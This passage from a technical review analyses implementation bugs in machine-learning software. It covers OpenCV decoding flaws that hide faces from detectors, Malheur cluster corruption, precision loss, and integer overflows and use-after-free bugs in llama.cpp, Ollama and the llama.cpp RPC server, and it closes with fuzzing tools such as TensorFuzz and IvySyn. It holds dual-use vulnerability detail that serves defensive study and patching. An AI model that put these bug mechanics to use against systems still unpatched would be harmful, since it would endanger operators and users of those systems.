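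Xiao and colleagues also saw deep learning frameworks and desktop viewers parse the same image differently. They were more worried about training data, because a poisoned picture can pass inspection if a person checks it in a viewer and the framework reads something else from the same file.

### Checking images with a second library

Stevens and colleagues propose a simple defence against the crashing images. Before OpenCV reads a file, a few lines of Python try to load it with the Python Imaging Library (PIL), and the program rejects the file if PIL raises an error. PIL let through 7 of the 3,197 crashing images, and Flickr's own image software let through 6.

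The paper gives PIL's miss rate as 0.0022%, but seven divided by 3,197 is 0.0022, or 0.22%. An earlier version of the paper has the same mistake.

The result also seems to conflict with the paper's statement that most of the images that crash OpenCV are valid from a rendering perspective. If PIL rejected 3,190 of them, then either most were not valid or PIL rejects many valid files. The second possibility would be a problem for the defence, and the miss rate can't rule it out, because a filter that rejected every file would have a miss rate of zero. The paper doesn't report how many harmless photographs PIL rejects.

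Even the corrected 0.22% is a poor measure of safety against a deliberate attack. Fuzzers usually produce many files that trigger the same bug, so the 3,197 images may represent only a handful of distinct faults. An attacker also needs only one file that works, and could use one of the seven or fuzz both libraries together to find files that PIL accepts but that crash OpenCV. The check also adds some exposure, since PIL now has to parse the untrusted file.

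The pre-check does not catch the altered portraits. According to Stevens and colleagues, these are correctly formatted JPEGs, so PIL loads them without an error and the program passes the original file to OpenCV, which decodes it wrongly. The check only tests whether PIL can load the file, then discards the decoded image. A better design would pass that image's pixels to the detector. OpenCV would then never decode the untrusted file, and a disagreement between the two decoders could no longer hide the face. The system would depend entirely on PIL's decoder, so this design makes sense only if that decoder is the better tested of the two, and it should run in a process with few privileges.

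### One archive that changes how other files are grouped

The Malheur case matters for a different reason, because the attacker's file can affect files that the attacker never touched. Each behaviour report is one row of Malheur's feature matrix, and all the rows sit in the same program's memory. Suppose three reports have these rows:

| Report | Row before | Row after corruption |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
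| B | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| C | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 |

Before the corruption, A and B belong together. Afterwards, B is closer to C, even though B's file on disk hasn't changed since its owner submitted it.

In the real program, the corruption requires two bugs. libarchive handled certain corrupt archives inconsistently and passed the results to Malheur. Malheur then calculated a memory address from a value that depended on the submitted data, and wrote there without properly checking that it was inside the intended array. Stevens and colleagues used steered fuzzing to look for archives that would send this write into the feature matrix. Their check forced a crash if the write's address fell between the start and end of the memory that held the features.

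An empty list of faces can have causes other than a bug, but a correct program has no reason to make a stray write into another input's features, so nearly every crash forced by this check is a real fault. The check doesn't show whether the write changes the final grouping, because the overwritten feature may hardly matter. Stevens and colleagues mark the bug as exploited and say that AFL could, given enough time, skew the clusters more and more, but they don't report how many files changed cluster or by how much.

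They also ran the proof of concept with address space layout randomisation turned off. This protection places a program's memory at different addresses each time the program starts, and modern operating systems normally leave it on. Without it, a write that hits the feature matrix once will tend to hit it again. Stevens and colleagues say that if the protection were on, the attacker would need a second bug that reveals where things are in memory. They add that success varies between operating systems and processor types. A working attack on a normally configured machine would therefore be considerably harder.

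An attacker could use such corruption to put a new malware sample in a harmless-looking cluster, or to fill the analyst's results with junk. The analyst would have trouble noticing, since every file on disk would still be intact. The analyst could check by rerunning the clustering without the suspect archive. If other people's files change clusters, the archive has affected more than its own row.

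Both repairs came quickly. Malheur's maintainer fixed the tool on 6 March 2016, and libarchive released its fix in version 3.2.0 on 1 May. Stevens and colleagues say that the repaired software rejects the corrupt archives on arrival, which prevents the attack. Of the seven bugs, these two are the most clearly confirmed, because the maintainers changed the code for a stated reason on a known date.

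Stevens and colleagues say the libarchive bug allowed code execution and affected every version of Linux and OS X, not just Malheur, because those systems include the library. An attacker who can run code can change the program's output directly, without targeting the feature matrix.

### Two searches for lost precision

Malheur's other bug is a loss of precision. Malheur divides each feature by the size of the whole row so that long and short reports can be compared fairly. It calculates the size as a 64-bit number but stores the result of the division in 32 bits. Stevens and colleagues ran their precision check on this step and found no tolerance at which the lost digits put a report in the wrong cluster.

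Some arithmetic makes this negative result more convincing than a failed search would be on its own. After the division, no feature is larger than 1. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so rounding a value between one half and 1 changes it by at most

$$2^{-25} \approx 0.00000003,$$

and smaller values change by less. With any tolerance above that, the check can never fire. Below it, the check fires on ordinary rounding, which would move a report only if the report lay almost exactly on the border between two clusters. A tester can do this calculation before starting the fuzzer and save the machine time. The paper's table of findings nevertheless lists misclustering as the impact of this bug, which its own experiment did not support.

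In scikit-learn, the loss of digits did have an effect. Stevens and colleagues read the code using their list of vulnerable components and found a problem in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the training data. scikit-learn relies on NumPy, a library for arrays of numbers. If a programmer gives NumPy a Python list without specifying the type of number it contains, NumPy infers the type. For some mixtures it uses "object", a catch-all type that lets each element keep its original type. scikit-learn checked that the training and test data had the same type. Both were "object", so they passed, even when one held whole numbers and the other held floating-point numbers.

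The difference matters for very large values. Python stores whole numbers of any length exactly, but a 64-bit floating-point number has only 53 significant binary digits. Above $2^{53}$ (9,007,199,254,740,992), it cannot represent every whole number, so $2^{53} + 1$ rounds to $2^{53}$. In the proof of concept, replacing whole numbers with floating-point numbers in the training data drastically changed the regression's learned weights and therefore its predictions.

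The bug is real, but it is less clear what an attacker gains from it. The attacker has to get enormous numbers into the training data and also influence their Python types, which someone who supplies a plain data file doesn't usually control. Linear regression is also very sensitive to extreme values, so anyone who can insert enormous numbers could probably distort the weights without the bug. The bug is still worth fixing, which maintainers can do by converting the data to one declared numeric type and reporting an error if a value changes in the conversion.

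### Are these attacks "strictly more powerful"?

The paper's abstract says implementation bugs allow "strictly more powerful attacks" than classic adversarial techniques. Taken literally, this means an attacker with such a bug can do everything an adversarial example can do, and more. The introduction claims only that these attacks *can* be more powerful.

The Malheur attack changes the data of other users. The altered portrait should work against any model that receives its pictures from the same decoder, and Stevens and colleagues note on a slide that this attack requires no queries to the model.

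The attacker sends no trial images to the victim, but the search did run a local copy of the detector on altered files, on the order of millions of them. Both that slide and the statement that the attack succeeds "from the first attempt" leave out this preparation. An attacker could avoid using a detector altogether by searching for files that two decoders render differently, but someone would still have to pick out the ones that hide a face.

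Taken literally, the claim that bug attacks are "strictly more powerful" than adversarial examples is wrong, because each kind of attack can do things the other can't. An adversarial example works on software with no bugs, whereas a bug attack stops working if someone fixes the bug or the victim uses a different decoder. Adversarial methods can also aim for a particular wrong label. The portrait experiment produced only "no face", and Stevens and colleagues did not demonstrate a decoder fault that made the detector report a chosen person. The exception is a bug that gives full code execution on the machine that runs the model, since the attacker can then return any answer. "Strictly more powerful" is accurate for such a bug until someone fixes it.

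None of the experiments compares the two approaches on the same task with the same access and the same amount of computing. The slides list making such a comparison and measuring what the attacker gains as future work.

### The dispute over OpenCV's confirmation

Stevens and colleagues write that by 27 January 2016 OpenCV's maintainers had acknowledged three vulnerabilities and would address them in future releases. Xiao and colleagues, who also looked for bugs in OpenCV, write however that Stevens's group did not find or release any vulnerabilities that OpenCV's developers had confirmed. They cite the public discussion of the report, issue 5956 on OpenCV's bug tracker, which they read on 3 September 2017.

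Both statements can be true, since a maintainer can acknowledge a report and promise to deal with it without ever reproducing the fault. An outside account from the time suggests that this happened. Bonaccorso (2017), in *Bug#872043*, recorded the two OpenCV CVEs for Debian, a Linux distribution that packages other people's software and maintains its own patched versions. The entry, dated 13 August 2017, says that the reporters were not helping OpenCV to identify the bugs and had not replied to several reminders, and that none of the versions were really testable. The Maryland paper links to a public Flickr album of crashing images, but this is much less information than a file, a version number and a stack trace for each bug.

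Xiao and colleagues stood to gain something from the comparison, because they say in the next sentence that developers had confirmed their own findings. But their description agrees with Bonaccorso's, and Debian had no stake in who got the credit.

MITRE's *CVE-2016-1516*, the official record, lists CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, as the assigner. It links to the Maryland paper and the OpenCV issue, among other sources, so the CVE is not fully independent confirmation of the paper.

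Other organisations disagreed widely about how serious the same bug was. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeated the claim that the double free lets attackers execute arbitrary code and listed its severity as 8.8 out of 10 in its database entry *CVE-2016-1516* (2017). Mariš (2017), in *CVE-2016-1516 opencv*, described it for the Linux company Red Hat as a way to crash OpenCV applications. Red Hat rated its impact as low in its own *CVE-2016-1516* and decided not to fix it in the two product versions listed there. The ratings differ mostly because they depend on whether one accepts that the bug allows code execution, the part of the claim with the least public evidence.

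OpenCV eventually fixed the double free, apparently as part of a larger clean-up. GitHub's *GHSA-CVHW-2593-5J2Q* (2021), an advisory for people who install OpenCV through Python, lists 3.3.1 as the first fixed version and links to a set of changes numbered 9376. Version 3.3.1 was out by 29 December 2017, when CIRCL's *CVE-2017-17760* (2017) reported a new buffer overflow in one of its image readers, so the fix reached users at most 23 months after the acknowledgement.

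The changes rewrote much of the image-reading code. Babioch (2018), of the security team at the Linux company SUSE, thought they had fixed the double free and an out-of-bounds write from 2017, but could not tell from a quick look which change was the fix, and found few details in the CVEs. SUSE's *Package Release Info* (2018) shows that the company had copied OpenCV's rewrite into its older version that April and listed both CVE-2016-1516 and CVE-2016-1517 as repaired. Copying the whole rewrite is reasonable when nobody can identify the faulty line. However, the fix is only weak evidence for the original report, because a rewrite can remove a bug that its developers never located, or miss one that they assume is gone.

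Some Debian users waited more than five years after the report for a fix. Debian's *CVE-2016-1516* lists separate updates for three older releases, and the one for stretch came out on 30 October 2021. Debian treated the crash from corrupt chunks as a minor issue, and Freexian, a company that supports old Debian releases, still lists the updated stretch package as vulnerable to it in *CVE-2016-1517*. The rendering fault that hid the face never received a CVE, so a maintainer would have to test an altered portrait to find out which version of OpenCV, if any, fixed it.

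## Fuzzing the code that reads images, archives and model files

The attacks on OpenCV and Malheur both started in a parser, the part of a program that reads a file and interprets its bytes. Parsers are probably the easiest code in a machine learning system to fuzz. Strangers can send them input directly, and a harness can call them without the delay of running a model. They also branch often, because one field determines how to read the next, so a coverage-guided fuzzer gets frequent feedback about which inputs reach new code. Many are written in C or C++, where a sanitizer can report the illegal memory accesses that wrong lengths cause.

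### Getting past the first checks

Many formats contain fields that have to agree with each other. A PNG image, for example, consists of chunks, each with a length, some data and a 32-bit checksum of the data. If a fuzzer alters the data at random, the old checksum matches about once in 4.3 billion tries, or once every 99 days at 500 runs a second. The decoder rejects the rest, so the code that runs after the check stays untested.

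A structure-aware fuzzer avoids this by using the file format. It splits the seed into fields, changes one, and writes the file out again with the lengths, offsets and checksums recalculated. The custom function in Google's Atheris example, which decompressed its input before altering it, was a simple case. Alternatively, the tester can switch off the checksum comparison in the test build only, but must then correct the checksum in any crashing file before trying it on the released program.

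However, a fuzzer that always repairs the lengths in its files never tests what the parser does with a wrong one, and wrong lengths cause most of the bugs in this section. The fuzzer should therefore repair most fields most of the time and leave one wrong on purpose.

Much cruder methods can work on a format without checksums, such as GGUF, a common format for language models. A bug report posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, describes 500 trials that each altered one to six random bytes in a valid GGUF file of about 13 kB. The parser rejected most of the altered files cleanly, but one crashed it. The same session also crashed a demonstration program that did not check whether loading had succeeded. The real loader does check, so the second crash was not a bug in the product.

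A fuzzer may also never reach the parser. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source projects, including llama.cpp, a widely used inference engine (software that loads a trained model and runs it). *Fuzz introspector* (2025), a coverage report from that December, covers a llama.cpp harness for loading models. The harness had reached 94 of 6,158 places where one function calls another. Nearly all the rest lay behind a single obstacle, and the largest function behind it was the GGUF parser, so this harness had apparently never parsed a model file. Other harnesses may have done better, but a maintainer could not assume that the parser was being tested just because llama.cpp was in OSS-Fuzz.

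### Fifteen CVEs in other people's code

The first broad search of this kind covered three deep learning frameworks. Xiao and colleagues counted more than 887,000 lines of code in TensorFlow 1.2.1, 590,000 in Torch and 127,000 in Caffe. All three also relied on a lot of code that their developers had not written. The researchers counted 137 dependencies for Caffe, 97 for TensorFlow and 48 for Torch, but these figures aren't comparable because the Caffe count is of linked system libraries and the other two are of imported Python and Lua modules.

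In their table of 15 CVEs, Xiao and colleagues name a dependency for every one:

| Dependency | Used by | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV (images) | Caffe, Torch | 11 |
| libjasper (images) | Caffe | 1 |
| OpenEXR (images) | Caffe | 1 |
| NumPy (arrays of numbers) | TensorFlow | 1 |
| wave.py (sound files) | TensorFlow | 1 |

Thirteen of the 15 bugs were in image libraries, and none was in a framework's own code. This may partly reflect where the researchers looked. They used traditional methods, "especially fuzzing", which suits decoders better than code that runs models. They don't say which method found which bug.

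The table lists most of the bugs as crashes or denial of service. The NumPy bug was in a function that pads an array. Given an empty array, the function computed a negative step and looped forever, so a malformed sound file could hang a sample TensorFlow program. In one OpenCV bug, the decoder for BMP images had room for a palette of 256 colours but read as many as the file specified, without checking that they would fit. Xiao and colleagues used this bug to take control of a machine running a sample Caffe classifier. That is much stronger evidence of code execution than there was for OpenCV's 2016 bugs.

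One of OpenCV's fixes is a good example of how to check an image's size. Before reserving memory for the image, the new code requires the width and height to be positive and below a limit. It then converts them to 64-bit numbers, multiplies them, and compares the number of pixels with another limit. The conversion has to come before the multiplication, because converting a product that has already overflowed doesn't correct it.

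### GGUF and the size that wraps round

Model files need the same kind of check. A GGUF file has four parts:

1. A header with the letters "GGUF", a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
2. The metadata, such as the model's vocabulary. Each entry is a key and a value, which can be a number, a string or an array.
3. A description of each tensor, with its name, dimensions, number type and position in the file.
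4. The numbers in the tensors.

A GGUF file contains only data, unlike the adapter files that could run code through PyTorch's loader. It is still dangerous because the loader uses the counts and lengths in the file to decide how much memory to reserve.

Suppose a program stores sizes in 32 bits, and a file declares $2^{30}+4$ elements of 4 bytes each. The program needs

$$(2^{30}+4) \times 4 = 2^{32}+16$$

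bytes. The largest number that fits in 32 bits is $2^{32}-1$, so the result wraps round to 16. The program reserves 16 bytes, enough for four elements, and then starts copying in more than a billion. The fifth element already lands outside the buffer.

In C, this wrapping is legal for unsigned numbers, which programs normally use for sizes. Clang's undefined-behaviour sanitizer therefore doesn't report it unless the tester turns on a separate check. AddressSanitizer reports the later write if the file contains enough data for the copying to reach it.

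The repair is to divide before multiplying:

```
if element_size != 0 and count > MAX_SIZE / element_size:
    reject the file
buffer = allocate(count * element_size)
```

Here `MAX_SIZE / element_size` rounds down to $2^{30}-1$, so the program rejects the file. Compilers also offer functions that multiply two numbers and report whether the result fits.

A file parser can make a stricter and more useful check by comparing the declared number of elements with the most that could fit in the rest of the file. Each string in a current GGUF file takes up at least 8 bytes, because a 64-bit length comes before the text, so 13,000 remaining bytes can hold at most 1,625 strings. This check prevents the overflow. It also stops a tiny file from making the program reserve an enormous amount of memory, which the multiplication check alone would allow on a 64-bit machine.

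### llama.cpp's repairs, one sum at a time

llama.cpp is the engine inside Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and many smaller programs, as Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, point out, so a fault in its GGUF loader can spread widely. Archibald, in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, describes six such faults, which the data company Databricks reported to the developers on 23 January 2024. In four of them, the loader multiplied a count from the file by the size of a record without checking the result. The counts were for metadata entries, tensors, array elements and strings in an array. In another, it added 1 to the length of a string, and the addition could wrap to zero. The sixth was a lookup. The loader used a type number from the file to pick an entry from a table of sizes, without checking that the table had such an entry.

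The developers merged the fixes on 29 January. On the same day Talos, Cisco's security research group, contacted them about the bug involving arrays of strings, which it had found independently. Talos' *CVE-2024-21825* includes an AddressSanitizer report of a write just past the end of a 192-byte buffer. Neither account attributes the discovery to fuzzing. Archibald's account goes through the source code function by function, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the bugs were found by reading the code.

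Two llama.cpp bugs from June 2025 show how a size check can fail. When llama.cpp copied a piece of its vocabulary, it converted the length to a signed 32-bit number and compared that with the size of the buffer. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that a very large length could pass this check because the conversion could make it negative, and therefore smaller than any buffer. The copying then used the original length. Build b5662 fixed this. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* describes a similar confusion of signed and unsigned numbers in the tokenizer, the code that splits text into the units a model reads. The later build b5721 fixed it. Text was enough to reach the tokenizer bug, so loading only trusted models would not have prevented it.

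The next month, OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) recorded another overflow in the GGUF loader. According to GitHub's *GHSA-vgg9-87g3-85w8*, the total size of the tensors overflowed. The developers fixed this, but in March 2026 someone reported a way to bypass the fix, which MITRE's *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in `mem_size` Calculation* (2026) records as CVE-2026-27940. This overflow was in the same function, in the calculation of how much memory to reserve. Build b8146 fixed it.

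A repair can miss this if it checks one sum but not the next sum that uses its result. Suppose sizes had only 8 bits, so that the largest is 255. A total of 250 passes the check. If the program then adds 10 for its own records, it gets 4 instead of 260.

The same month, GitHub's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) described a third variant, CVE-2026-33298, in the function that calculates the size of a single tensor. The function could return 4 MB when the correct size was in the exabytes. The advisory lists builds before b7437 as affected but b7824 as the fixed build, which leaves a gap of almost 400 builds. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) reproduces the official record, which more safely counts all builds before b7824 as affected.

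By then, the developers had fixed essentially the same mistake in the counts, the size of one tensor, the total for all tensors and the memory allocation. It would have been better to respond to the first report by writing a single function for adding and multiplying sizes and using it everywhere in the loader.

### The ten CVEs of August 2026

Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, looked for a wider range of faults. They examined three places where llama.cpp's native code receives data or memory from another part of a system: the Android interface, its bundled web server, and GGUF metadata. They published ten CVEs on 7 August 2026, numbered CVE-2026-43622 to CVE-2026-43632 with one number unused.

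The two most severe are use-after-free bugs in the web server. An option lets the server unload an idle model to save memory. Before handling a request, the server checks that the model is loaded, but it doesn't keep the model locked while it reads the rest of the request. If the idle timer runs out during that time, one thread frees the model while another keeps using its vocabulary. Tokarev and Itach confirmed the fault with AddressSanitizer and got the server to read an address they had chosen, but they did not achieve code execution. The fix is to hold the lock for as long as a request needs the model, and to clear every pointer to the vocabulary when the server unloads the model.

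The old Android example program had a related bug, in which one thread could free the model's working memory while another was generating text. Tokarev and Itach report achieving code execution by exploiting this bug. Build b7446 removed the old program, but many apps had copied its code, and those copies don't update automatically. Tokarev and Itach call the bug partially patched because the replacement program still lacks locks in its native code.

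Other bugs in the set are more like the GGUF overflows. llama.cpp can save a conversation's state to a file and restore it later, which requires parsing another format. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* describes an index that the program read from such a file and used without checking its range. Build b8487 fixed the bug. Averlon's *CVE-2026-43629* describes an unchecked multiplication during the same kind of restore. Both bugs are harder to reach than a bug in the model loader because an attacker needs write access to the folder of saved files.

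Five of the ten were still unpatched in build b9445 when Tokarev and Itach last checked, on 1 June 2026. They included both server bugs, the multiplication in the restore code, and another unchecked multiplication in a function that prepares batches of text. Tokarev and Itach found the fault described in Averlon's entry still present almost 400 builds after b9058, which the entry gives as the last affected build. A reader could easily take the entry to mean that b9059 is safe.

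llama.cpp has released more than 3,000 builds since that check, so some of the five may have repairs by now. Anyone who depends on this should look at the code of the build in use, or apply the patches that Tokarev and Itach published for all five. Until then, their advice is to leave the idle option off on any server that takes requests from strangers, and to restore saved states only from trusted sources.

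### Ollama's missing comparison

Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, had a simpler fault in its own GGUF code. According to GCVE (2026), versions before 0.17.1 accepted files in which a tensor's declared position and size extended past the end of the file. When Ollama converted such a tensor to a more compact number format, it read past its buffer and copied whatever was there into the new model, which could include passwords for other services and parts of other users' conversations. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet, though not all of them necessarily ran a vulnerable version. It rates the bug, CVE-2026-7482, at 9.1 out of 10.

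The arithmetic didn't overflow here. The declared size was simply false, and Ollama didn't compare it with the length of the file.

msuiche, in *Bleeding Llama*, traces the fault to a rewrite. The original C++ loader keeps a count of the bytes left in the file and refuses to read more than that. Ollama's developers rewrote the loader in Go, and the new version lost this rule. In msuiche's account, Go's reading function stopped quietly at the end of the file and left the rest of the buffer unfilled. That is slightly different from the official description of a read past the buffer, but the repair is the same in both cases. The loader has to check the declared size against the file and treat a short read as an error.

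Go normally prevents out-of-bounds reads, but a memory-safe language is not a full defence, especially where the program passes data to code that bypasses the language's checks. Differential testing would have suited this case, because a fuzzer that ran both loaders could have reported any file that only Ollama accepted.

### Tensor descriptions sent over a network

Tensor descriptions can also arrive over a network. llama.cpp has an optional RPC (remote procedure call) server, which lets several machines share the work of running one model. Another machine sends the server a description of each tensor, with its type, dimensions and memory location, and the server parses it without requiring a login.

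It also has a long history of missing checks. OSV's *CVE-2024-42477* (2024) describes an unchecked type number that could make the server read outside a table of sizes. Archibald had described the same kind of fault in the GGUF loader about seven months earlier. A later change made llama.cpp check the type before building a tensor, added bounds checks, and made the server return errors in places where it used to abort.

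That was not enough. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes how the server skipped all bounds checks if one field of the description was zero, which gave an attacker access to any of the program's memory. Build b8492 fixed this. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) reproduces an August record stating that the repair only rejected the zero field and left the fields for the operation and its settings unchecked. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* covers another case, in which bad dimensions could stop the server, and Debian still lists its packages as vulnerable.

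The most recent serious flaw is CVE-2026-137567. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped its bounds check when a copy's destination was a tensor with no elements. The copy could then write outside the intended memory, which could crash the server or let an attacker run code. Min P. Hong of SEWORKS found the flaw, though Faisal doesn't say how. It affects builds b11450 to b12657 and was fixed in b12658, released on 24 November 2026. VulnCheck, which had also assigned Cyera's CVEs, disclosed the flaw two days later. Nobody had reported any attacks by then.

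Code can skip the check for an empty tensor, since there is nothing to copy, but this is unsafe if later code copies anyway, for example because it takes the length from the source tensor. The safe order is to validate every field first and then handle special values. Operators who have never started the RPC server are not affected. The project's documentation calls the server "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network.

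### Would fuzzing have found these bugs?

| Bug | Stated way of finding it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Six GGUF faults, January 2024 | None | Fixed 29 January 2024 |
| CVE-2025-53630, total tensor size | None | Fixed, then bypassed |
| CVE-2026-27940, the bypass | "Unknown" | Fixed in b8146 |
| CVE-2026-33298, size of one tensor | None | Fixed in b7824 |
| Cyera's ten, August 2026 | Audit of the code | Five unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
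| CVE-2026-7482, Ollama | Apparently an audit | Fixed in 0.17.1 |
| CVE-2026-137567, RPC server | None | Fixed in b12658 |

None of these accounts credits fuzzing. The clearest example of a GGUF parser bug credited to fuzzing is the crash from 500 trials on Hugging Face, a much smaller result. People who report bugs often don't say how they found them, so the table is weak evidence that fuzzing would have missed these bugs.

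Flipping bits one at a time should have found the simplest overflows. In the textbook example, a valid file with four elements differs from the dangerous one by a single bit. A file of 13,000 bytes has 104,000 bits, and a fuzzer that flips each in turn at 500 runs a second finishes in three and a half minutes. Crucible's *Fuzzing llama.cpp*, a guide to a fuzzer for model files, describes a set-up that needs little more than a harness around the GGUF loading function, built with AddressSanitizer. Crucible's *Known CVEs* cites security researchers who called GGUF the least fuzzed of the common model formats, and counts more than 20 CVEs in GGUF parsing since January 2024. Crucible's developers have an interest in presenting GGUF as under-fuzzed, but the OSS-Fuzz coverage also supports that view. A likely explanation for the early bugs is that nobody had run a working fuzzer on the parser.

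The later overflows are harder to trigger. The total size of the tensors overflows only if the file contains several tensor descriptions that each pass their own checks. Random changes rarely produce such a file, but a structure-aware fuzzer has a reasonable chance if it writes very large, consistent dimensions.

The use-after-free bugs in the web server are even harder for a file fuzzer to find, because the fault depends on the timing of two threads and no single input causes it every time. Tokarev and Itach found them by reading the code. They first followed normal operation on one thread, then drew two threads side by side on a timeline and looked for a moment when one could free memory the other still needed. They then checked whether the code allowed that order of events and wrote a test. Some of the suspicious cases turned out to be impossible to trigger, as is common with code reading,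 whereas a crash found by fuzzing proves that some input can trigger the bug.

Once the first bug is found, though, reading the code has a big advantage over fuzzing. A person who has seen one unchecked multiplication can search the source for all the others in an afternoon, while a fuzzer may keep crashing on the first until someone fixes it. The best use of a fuzzer's crash is therefore to start a search for similar code.

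### Defences for people who load untrusted files

The most effective defence is in the parser. Before it reserves any memory, it should check every size calculation for overflow, compare every count and offset with the bytes left in the file, and cap dimensions at limits no real model exceeds.

Since some bugs will remain, the loader should also run with few privileges. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, recommends containers or virtual machines. A separate process with no network access, no stored passwords and a memory limit would contain most of the damage from a malicious model. This helps less when several users share the process, as with Ollama, because the data worth stealing is already inside it. A sandbox also doesn't stop a corrupted model from giving wrong answers.

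Simpler file formats leave less room for bugs. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, safetensors stores only the weights and one block of metadata in JSON, a common text format. It leaves out the instructions that make PyTorch's older format dangerous, and it needs less parsing than GGUF. But Unit 42 adds that researchers have found ordinary vulnerabilities in applications that use such formats. A loader still has to check that each tensor's position and size keep it within the file.

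Operators also need to know which copy of the parser they run, because a fix in llama.cpp doesn't protect an application that includes an older copy. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) still marked two releases as "needs evaluation" on 18 March, six days after the bug became public with a fix available.

Finally, maintainers should fuzz every repair. The usual regression test checks that the program now rejects the crashing file, so it covers only the one route that the finder reported. That test would have passed after the fix for CVE-2025-53630, even though the fix could still be bypassed. A better procedure is to run a structure-aware fuzzer on the repaired function for at least a few hours, using the crashing file and a valid file whose sizes are just below the new limit as seeds. The valid file passes the new check, so the fuzzer can test the calculations that follow.

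## Generating inputs that reach the numerical code

Altering the bytes of an image file tests the decoder well but hardly tests the arithmetic that follows. To find bugs in the arithmetic, testers usually call the operators directly. But operators reject most random inputs, and code coverage, which guides a fuzzer well through a parser, is a poor guide to numerical code.

PyTorch's `bmm` function, which multiplies two stacks of matrices, is a good example of the first obstacle. Molina, Naziri and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning*, use it to explain input checks. The first tensor must have three dimensions, and so must the second. The two stacks must hold the same number of matrices, and the matrices in the first must have as many columns as those in the second have rows. If each of these four conditions held one time in ten, one input in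 10,000 would get through. For a generator that gives each tensor one to six dimensions, with lengths from 0 to 10, the chance is about

$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{11} \times \frac{1}{11} = \frac{1}{4356}.$$

Many functions accept a larger share of generated inputs. The share that passes a function's own checks is called the validity ratio. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (Naziri, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured an average ratio of 13.9% for random inputs to PyTorch and TensorFlow functions.

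The second obstacle is that almost all inputs can take the same path through a classifier, as Xiao and colleagues found with images in 2017. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that the low-level code has plenty of branches, but many of them depend on the sizes of the matrices, which the model's design fixes, and few depend on the values in them. Coverage can therefore still help a fuzzer that calls one operator with varying shapes and types, but it helps much less when only the values change.

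### Novelty measured by activations

Instead of coverage, Odena and Goodfellow used the network's activations, which change when the values do. Activations are the numbers a network's layers compute on the way to an answer. Their tool, TensorFuzz, adds random noise to an image, runs the network, and compares the resulting list of activations with the lists it has already stored. If the nearest stored list is further away than a chosen threshold, the tool keeps the image for further alteration.

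Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the tool has stored one list, (2.0, 1.0). An image that gives (2.1, 1.0) is only 0.1 away, so the tool discards it. One that gives (2.6, 1.8) is

$$\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2} = 1.0$$

away, so the tool keeps it. With a threshold of zero, nearly every image would count as new and the measure would give no guidance.

In one experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a cost function they had deliberately written badly. No image in the dataset produced a NaN. TensorFuzz found an image that did in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples. In another experiment, they compared a 32-bit classifier with a copy cut down to 16 bits. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images, but for 70% of the images it tried, TensorFuzz found a nearby image on which they disagreed. Random search with the same number of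 alterations found no new disagreements.

These results concern a model's numerical behaviour. The method does little to find memory-safety bugs, because memory addresses mostly depend on sizes and TensorFuzz only produces images of the correct size, with pixel values in the normal range. The fault in the NaN experiment was planted, so the experiment doesn't show how common such faults are. When the 16-bit copy gives a different answer, the cause may be ordinary rounding.

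### IvySyn, from a native crash back to Python

Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *IvySyn*, looked for memory errors and used no coverage feedback. Their tool fuzzes kernels, the native C or C++ functions that do an operator's work. Native code declares the type of every argument, which Python code usually doesn't, so the tool can choose suitable values without anyone writing annotations. It works as follows:

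1. It finds the kernels. TensorFlow's all derive from one common class, and PyTorch lists its own in a single file. IvySyn skips those that share state with other code.
2. It hooks them. IvySyn renames each kernel and puts a wrapper in its place, so that any call to the kernel starts the fuzzer.
3. It runs the developers' own tests. A kernel often crashes or misbehaves if a harness calls it without the right set-up. A developer's test has already done the set-up by the time it calls the kernel.
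4. It alters the arguments by type. For tensors, it has a pool that includes random and zero-length dimensions, extreme values and up to 15 dimensions. Other pools hold empty lists, zeros and very long strings. The original arguments from the test go into the pools too. IvySyn then works through the combinations.
5. It logs the number of the combination it is trying. After a crash, the last number in the log identifies the input. A separate process reruns the test until it finishes without crashing.
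6. It works back to Python. The frameworks keep a record of which Python function leads to which kernel. IvySyn looks up the crashing kernel, converts the arguments to Python and runs the resulting short program to see whether the crash happens again.

The last step matters because a layer above the kernel may reject the input that crashed it. IvySyn found crashes in 184 kernels and reproduced them from Python for 135 of those kernels. Nearly all the PyTorch crashes it could not reproduce were in kernels that no Python function exposed.

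IvySyn hooked 1,440 kernels but fuzzed only 1,159, because no developer test reached the other 281. Developers fixed 61 vulnerabilities and assigned 39 CVEs based on its findings. Random dimension sizes were the most productive alteration, accounting for 46 of the 135 reproduced crashes and 21 of the CVEs.

The CVE count covers bugs of very different severity. Twenty-two of the 39 were aborts, in which a TensorFlow sanity check failed and stopped the process. Christou and colleagues examined 55 of the illegal memory accesses with AddressSanitizer. Of these, 28 were null pointer dereferences, which normally only crash the program. The other 27 were more serious, such as writes past the end of a buffer or reads from an address the caller could influence.

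The IvySyn paper also compares its tool with Google's Atheris on 308 TensorFlow and 283 PyTorch kernels. The table gives the median number of crashes over five runs.

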